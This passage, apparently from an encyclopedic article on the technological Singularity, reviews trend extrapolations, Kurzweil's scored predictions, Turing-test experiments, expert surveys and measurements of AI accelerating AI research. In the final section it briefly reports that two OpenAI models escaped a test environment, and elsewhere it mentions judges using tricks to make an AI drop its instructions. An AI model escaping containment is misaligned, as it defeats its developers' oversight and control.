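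A formula that had fitted about nineteen centuries of data therefore failed within four decades, even though there was no disaster or shortage. Extending a long trend requires knowing which process produced it and whether that process is still running.

### Milestones from the origin of life to the computer

Kurzweil's second data set is a list of turning points, such as the first cells, the first humans, farming, printing and the computer. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened. The gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, places these events on a hyperbola, which would give the series a true mathematical singularity.

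Much of the pattern could come from the way people remember the past. A historian who lists 25 great events will include several from the last century and perhaps one from the whole Cambrian period. A list drawn up in 1900 would probably also have had events clustered towards 1900.

The data came from Modis, who had gathered them for his own research and became one of the chart's harshest critics. He tried to find independent sources but admitted that he had largely failed. Only one of his fourteen lists, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, gave dates for the whole period. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied another without dates, so Modis added them. A third consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a fourth came from a biology assignment that a professor had posted online. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and presented the result as evidence from fifteen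 independent sources.

Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone followed by a gap of 10 years adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100 years. Nobody measures complexity separately, so the method only calculates it from the reciprocals of the gaps.

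He then compared an exponential curve, on which milestones come ever faster, with an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, so that milestones slow down. Both fitted the past about equally well, except that the exponential curve overestimated the latest point. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports that the exponential curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. It adds that none had yet occurred.

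That was a fair test of the exponential curve, which failed it. The S-curve's prediction soon looked wrong too. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, ten years before the S-curve's date. He drew up a new list of 128 events, 25 of which he took from ChatGPT and then checked and edited, and expects the next milestone in about 2050. His earlier curve put the peak of complexity in the 1990s, and the new one puts it at about the present. Both he and Kurzweil thus find a turning point close to the time of writing, as one would expect if the lists reflect their makers' position in time.

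### S-curves, Moore's law and Kurzweil's reply

Modis has a more general objection that does not depend on milestones. He argues that growth in nature is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially at first, then more slowly as they use up the grass. The result is an S-curve whose early part looks just like an exponential curve.

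Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated when an S-curve becomes distinguishable from an exponential curve. When the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, which he considered a visible difference. The ceiling is then only about seven times the current level. He concluded that the trends Kurzweil describes as approaching their knee have little growth left. This argument makes the ceiling depend on the position of the knee, which Modis had shown to be arbitrary.

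His forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. The Intel chip he cited as a sign of the slowdown had about 3 billion, and Apple released one with 57 billion in 2021. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to pause at about a third of the population, but roughly two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2024.

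Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 but that computing would keep improving, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. His price series supports this view, since growth continued through four such replacements. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves can form a large one. The series does not rule this out. The four past replacements are a reason to expect a fifth, but they don't guarantee that it will arrive on time.

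Keeping the trend going has also required more research. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research effort by dividing companies' spending on chip research by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number kept rising while the density of transistors kept growing by about 35% a year.

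This finding counts against the first step of Kurzweil's law. If better tools made each round of progress easier, the same number of researchers should have achieved more each year, but they achieved much less. The second step, in which success attracts more resources, describes the history of chips well. However, such growth depends on someone being willing and able to keep raising the budget, and spending on chip research cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

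### World output since 10,000 BCE

Whether budgets can keep growing depends partly on the world economy, and its long-run record is more favourable to Kurzweil. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, assembled estimates of annual world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output rose from $1.6 billion, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $74 trillion. It took thousands of years to double at first, and its latest doubling took 19 years.

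Roodman fitted a model in which a larger economy tends to grow faster, but chance events such as plagues and wars can speed it up or set it back. He hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But in 10,000 simulated futures starting from 2019, output almost always became infinite. The middle estimate for when this would happen was 2047, give or take 16 years.

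A simple example shows how growth can accelerate. An economy produces 1 unit a year from 1 unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People can now invest four times as much as before, which adds 4 units to each input and brings each to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

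Standard economic models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Roodman finds that assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research. His model also allows for ideas becoming harder to find, if investment grows fast enough, so the work of Bloom and his colleagues does not refute it.

The model fits some periods badly. Roodman tested it by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking whether it predicted that year's output. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than it predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower. The line on his chart implies that world output would be growing by more than 8% a year in 2026, but it has grown by about 3% a year recently. The early data are also partly guesswork. Since most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, output in those centuries mainly tracks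 population. Most of Roodman's curve therefore describes the same history as the 1960 formula and does not independently confirm hyperbolic growth.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the fall in birth rates to explain why growth stopped accelerating. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Before birth rates fell, higher output led to more children, and the larger workforce raised output further. When richer societies stopped having more children, labour no longer increased with output. If AI could do the work of people, companies could expand their workforce by building more machines, and this feedback might return. On this account, the past shows how explosive growth could happen, but whether it will happen depends on what AI can do.

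Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast either. When he added depletable natural resources to his model, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the model's infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could change abruptly in either direction. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like as it approached a singularity. In his model, companies produce goods with labour and "information capital", meaning rapidly improving computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, scarce labour holds the economy back however cheap computers become.

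The growth rate in this model rises exponentially but stays finite at every date, so Nordhaus's singularity is not a mathematical one. He sets the threshold at 20% annual growth. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years.

He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would also speed up growth. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from them. He then applied six tests to production, using US data that end in 2014 or 2015:

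| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
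| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computing appear as fast productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test answers the complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of free apps and better phones. If companies were getting far more out of computers than the statistics record, the industries that use computers should show unexplained gains.

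Nordhaus (2021) is the published version of the study. It also checks whether capital goods are becoming very cheap and whether wages are accelerating, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth had slowed.

The tests are good evidence that no economic take-off was under way by 2015. The estimates that put a take-off a century or more away are less reliable, because Nordhaus extended slow trends at a steady pace, and the hypothesis he was testing is that the pace will change. In his own simulation, growth looks unremarkable for decades before it surges. A commenter on the forum summary argued that slow periods do tend to persist, and would therefore add at least 20 to 40 years to Roodman's date.

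An elasticity above 1 may not be necessary either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data, and the data make machines more productive. More data or more capital alone leads only to finite growth, but together they reinforce each other until output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen even if labour and capital complement each other at any given moment. Nordhaus's first test could therefore miss an approaching singularity, although this result is a theorem about a model and not a measurement of any economy.

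### What growth figures can show about AI

Nordhaus's data end before companies began to use large language models. Since the late 1940s, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses has grown by an average of about 2.1% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 33 years. In an economy approaching Nordhaus's threshold, it would have to grow much faster than that.

A rise in overall economic growth would be weaker evidence of what AI contributes as a worker or researcher, because part of it could come from investment in AI. A new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, even if nobody later becomes more productive by using it. Output per hour is the better guide to Nordhaus's second test, although he used a broader measure that also accounts for the amount of capital.

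Recent growth is far below 20% a year, so AI has not yet set off explosive growth. It could still do so later, since its effect may be delayed for years, as electricity's was. But slow productivity growth isn't evidence for the Singularity, because productivity would also grow slowly if AI were an ordinary technology.

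## Scored predictions and expert surveys

People can check how the Singularity thesis's forecasts have fared so far, although productivity figures are not yet enough to distinguish the thesis from its rivals. Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check than most futurists' because he has published hundreds of dated predictions.

### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 86%, a figure Diamandis still used in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026).

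Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category included predictions he thought would come true within a few years. He argued that the book dated its predictions by decade, so a short delay should not count as an error. He also accused his critics of picking out his mistakes. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. His complaint was fair, and the remedy is for someone else to grade every prediction.

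Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised such a test on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to grade them and nine did so, according to *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Each grader went through the statements in a different random order, which kept anyone from choosing easy ones. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, made a separate assessment.

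Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 graders. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020) reports much worse results.

| Predictions and graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | 12% (his "partially correct") | 2% |
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
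| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The 12-point gap between the two groups of volunteers shows how much a score depends on who gives it. Some graders may not have known about products that already existed, as Kurzweil's defenders suggested, but that would have to explain a 44-point gap between the score Kurzweil gave himself and the more generous group's score. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) considered his predictions surprisingly good but his assessment of them very inaccurate.

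The first half of that verdict is harder to support than the second, because nobody knows what score an ordinary well-informed person would have got. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was far better than chance, but admitted that he had no good way to estimate what chance would give. Some of the predictions were also easy, such as the graders' top choice for 2019, that the "human underclass" would still be an issue. Their second choice was more impressive. Kurzweil had foreseen that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases somewhere recorded practically everything they did.

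### How wording drives the score

In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Graders can score this prediction without interpretation because it named one public event and a deadline.

He was equally clear, and wrong, in predicting that by 2019 an "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be "widely available and fully convincing". Every volunteer who graded this statement marked it false. A vaguer prediction that people would use touch in virtual reality might have been marked true, because vibrating game controllers could count as touch.

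The dispute over wearable computers is about what words mean. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned small music players to their blouses, and he considers any computer that serves an individual a personal computer. That definition is reasonable, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. Health monitors woven into underwear did fit the description, but they were not common. Whether a grader calls the prediction true therefore depends on whether they stress "computers" rather than "embedded" or "commonly".

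The way a text is divided into predictions also affects its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two statements. One grader marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only bold claim had failed.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects that such readings make Kurzweil technically correct even though nobody recognises the world he described. It cites his statement in a 2005 talk that "by 2010 computers will disappear", which he could defend by pointing to the tiny processors inside other objects.

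A lecturer told Singularity University's first class that a full simulation of the human brain should be possible by 2018. Nobody produced one. On any ordinary reading the forecast failed by a wide margin, although here too the lecturer could argue that "possible" does not mean "done". A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and in 2018 the roundworm, with about 300, was one of the few animals whose nervous system scientists had fully mapped.

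### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast is that AI will reach human level in 2029. Experts in 1999 ridiculed the date and assumed that such AI was a century or more away, according to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Popular Mechanics article reprinted in a Croatian newspaper.

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kapor betting that none would. They made the bet through the Long Now Foundation, with the proceeds going to a charity of the winner's choice. In the test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

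Turing left most of the details open, so *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) supplies them:

1. A committee picks three judges and three human contestants. The committee consists of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member, or people who stand in for them.
2. Each judge chats with the computer and with each of the three humans for two hours. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. Each judge then decides whether each contestant is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
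4. Each judge also ranks the four contestants from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

The computer must meet both conditions. The ranking is demanding because someone has to come last, so even a machine that no judge could tell from a person would sometimes come last by chance. A session includes at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

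In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced some judges in a Turing test that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Port recounts in *Tehisaru tajub kaasroboti inimlikkust päris inimesest ehedamana* that critics said it had exploited the judges' patience with a child writing in a foreign language. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and published a conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed the test.

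### Experiments with the Turing test

The evidence has since become much stronger. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose first results appeared in 2025, reports 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Judges who were only guessing would choose the AI half the time.

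| AI system | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The systems were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With minimal instructions that left out this character, the same systems did much worse, even though they were still told that they were taking part in a Turing test. ELIZA was included to check that the judges were paying attention. Some judges chose it as the human because it was rude, and they didn't expect rudeness from an AI.

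Jones and Bergen then extended the games to 15 minutes. GPT-5 won 59% of them and Llama 3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time therefore helped judges catch the weak program but not the strong ones.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 could pass as human in Finnish. They expected it to fail, because AI systems learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the AI and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but in the 23 exchanges where judges explicitly cited it, they were right twice and wrong 15 times.

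These games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but participants judged one conversation while answering questions in another, and each asked only about five questions. A judge with the two hours the bet allows could press much further. In an earlier test that Segersven and Henttonen describe, an AI system handled rock-climbing slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Neither experiment used expert judges, but the bet's committee could select them. It is unclear how much experts would help Kapor. In Jones and Bergen's games, people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. But the most successful judges typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making an AI drop its instructions, and a committee could teach its judges to do the same.

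The bet remains open. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 525 forecasters give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). The same page lists a related forecast for when an AI will pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". The median date is May 2029, with a 25% chance that it happens after October 2033, which implies a chance of between 50% and 75% by the end of 2029. Since the bet also involves long interviews and wary judges, the difference suggests that forecasters are reacting to details of the rules or that their answers are inconsistent.

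Even a clear win for Kurzweil would not settle whether AI had reached human-level intelligence. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's original games. Far more asked about daily life, opinions and feelings, and some correctly identified the human because that person didn't know something. To pass, a machine must therefore hide abilities that exceed ours. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

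### What AI researchers expect

Surveys address human-level AI more directly, but they require a definition of it. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Vincent Müller questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of conferences on the theory of AI, attendees of conferences on human-level AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI researchers. They asked each group when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

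AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question is when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the date by which the typical respondent, or the combined forecast in the AI Impacts surveys, gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

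| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Most professions | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | – | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | – | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | – | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Both questions concern what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone chooses to use them. Yet in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. People may picture a surgeon's or teacher's whole job when they read "occupation" and something small when they read "task". Researchers also tend to give later dates when asked for the probability of the milestone by a given year than when asked for the year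 it will reach a given probability.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty, since people who expect dramatic progress may be more willing to answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of those from the conference on human-level AI replied, but only 10% of the Greek association's members did.

Researchers' median estimate of when AI could do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after ChatGPT appeared. This sudden change suggests that the earlier estimates had little basis. Researchers had also been too cautious about some nearer milestones. In 2016 they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and it could do so by about 2023. Even after the change, their median date for every task was 18 years later than Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, although his milestone may be easier to reach.

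Whether experts predict AI better than other people is disputed. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared published predictions and concluded that those of AI experts looked just like those of amateurs. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. The correction removes one reason for ignoring experts but does not show that their predicted dates are accurate.

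A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The question covered only current approaches and gave no date, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect a new method to produce human-level AI by 2029.

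Metaculus forecasters give a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They are self-selected members of the public, and many probably follow AI closely, so they are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. Still, Kurzweil's date looked absurd to experts in 1999 and is now within the range that many serious forecasters expect. He deserves credit for that, whether or not AI meets his deadline exactly.

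### Nanobots, long life and merging

Orf reports that Kurzweil told The Guardian that by the early 2030s, medical progress would give people back each year of life they lose to ageing. The merger he expects by 2045 depends on robots in the brain's capillaries. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, points out that these are predictions and that no technology has demonstrated such abilities.

Nobody can score these predictions yet, but earlier ones like them have done badly. The 2019 graders unanimously rejected five statements, all of them about convincing virtual presence or touch. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that Kurzweil had predicted software better than new hardware or biology. Speech recognition and translation had arrived, though late, while computers built from carbon nanotubes showed no sign of arriving. He was also sometimes wrong about how better computers would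 affect society. The New Atlantis singled out his prediction that they would have brought "continued economic expansion" by 2009, a year in which world output shrank.

Kurzweil's own theory helps explain the difference. He limits the law of accelerating returns to information technologies, which he says can keep improving because storing or sending a bit takes almost no resources. He gives razors as an example of something the law doesn't cover, since their number of blades won't keep doubling. A robot in a capillary has to move through blood without causing a clot, and faster chips don't shorten the years that doctors have to watch patients to find out whether it harms them.

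He replies that medicine became an information technology once scientists could read the genome, and in 2010 he pointed out that the cost of reading DNA had halved every year since 1990. But reading a gene is much easier than curing a disease. American life expectancy was about 79 in both 2010 and 2024, with a fall during the Covid-19 pandemic in between. If cheaper data led directly to longer lives, life expectancy should have clearly risen over those years.

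Success in AI might not bring the merger Kurzweil forecast any closer. When he made the bet with Kapor, he expected engineers to reach human-level AI by working out how the brain operates and copying it, which would also have helped them connect brains to computers. Instead, the systems that now pass for people learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. Engineers built them without finding out how a human brain produces a sentence, so people who want to connect brains to computers still have to work out most of how the brain operates.

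## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

On 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, Sam Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026) quotes him adding, "This is the moment." Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, replied that today's models cannot make themselves smarter, since their weights stay fixed and each improvement requires a new training run. The escaped models, for example, learned nothing from escaping. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code for the software around them, but point out that people start each of these loops.

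### Self-improvement with fixed weights

A model can help build its successor even though, as Riemer and Peter correctly say, its own weights are fixed. It can write the successor's training code, produce examples for it to learn from and suggest changes to its design.

People do start every loop, but that might mean pressing a button or making every important decision, so it matters how much of the work they still do. AI can contribute to AI research in three ways:

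- People run the research, and AI makes them faster.
- AI runs the research. It decides what to try, carries out the experiments and designs the next model.
- Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, so progress keeps accelerating even with no additional people or chips.

Only the last is an intelligence explosion.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of AI's ability to work independently. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the "50% time horizon". METR calculates it as follows:

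1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these values:

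| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The original study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated estimate of about three and a half months for recent models. At that rate, the time horizon grows roughly tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold on the older trend.

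The newest values are very imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, and there were too few failures for METR to locate its limit. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

A 12-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can replace an employee for 12 hours. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people who are new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it well. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, unlike much real work. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a widely used benchmark.

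Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in everyday work there are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. From June to October, the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than those extrapolations predicted. This is a strong objection to using METR's chart to forecast when AI will do whole research projects, but a weaker one to the claim that AI is improving quickly, since the real tasks it could complete also got longer.

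Faster improvement in AI does not prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that capability began improving faster on three of four measures, but not the fourth, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed this method when AI could do little research, so a single invention can speed up progress without AI accelerating its own development.

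### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a measure that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this loss on code from the company's own software. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and fell to about 0.76 in 2026. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

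In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the more specific explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once.

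If gw is right, the slow line understates human researchers' progress before 2026 and the steep line overstates their pace afterwards. Averaging over both periods avoids this problem. From GPT-4 in 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, the loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop, though AI may have contributed to the latest part of the fall.

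Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks:

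| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored well below o1 and o3. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and early 2025, and might have mistaken the change in 2026 for a sudden advance across the whole field.

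### Whether AI makes developers faster

In early 2025 METR ran an experiment to test whether AI speeds people up, recruiting 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for years. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most chose the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

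The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster. People who feel more productive with AI may therefore be wrong about whether it helps at all.

A later experiment with newer AI tools gave different results. METR (2026) estimates that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original developers who returned, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate is 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, because the experiment likely missed the developers and tasks that benefit most. For example, developers who refuse to work without AI cannot take part in a trial that sometimes forbids it.

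In a METR survey published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between the believed and measured effects of AI.

Anthropic measures code output rather than surveying people. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues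 disagree with his conclusion.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a leading AI company comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers studied scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

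METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It wrote that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae gives the share as about 80%, but METR was very unsure of that figure.

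In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the company would not progress 12 times as fast.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited later from the same kind of reinforcement learning.

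METR's conclusions partly allow for this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that other causes "likely played a large role" in late 2025. METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is about October 2026, a year later. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public report. Later data could help settle the matter, because a single improvement in training should raise the rate of progress once, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising it.

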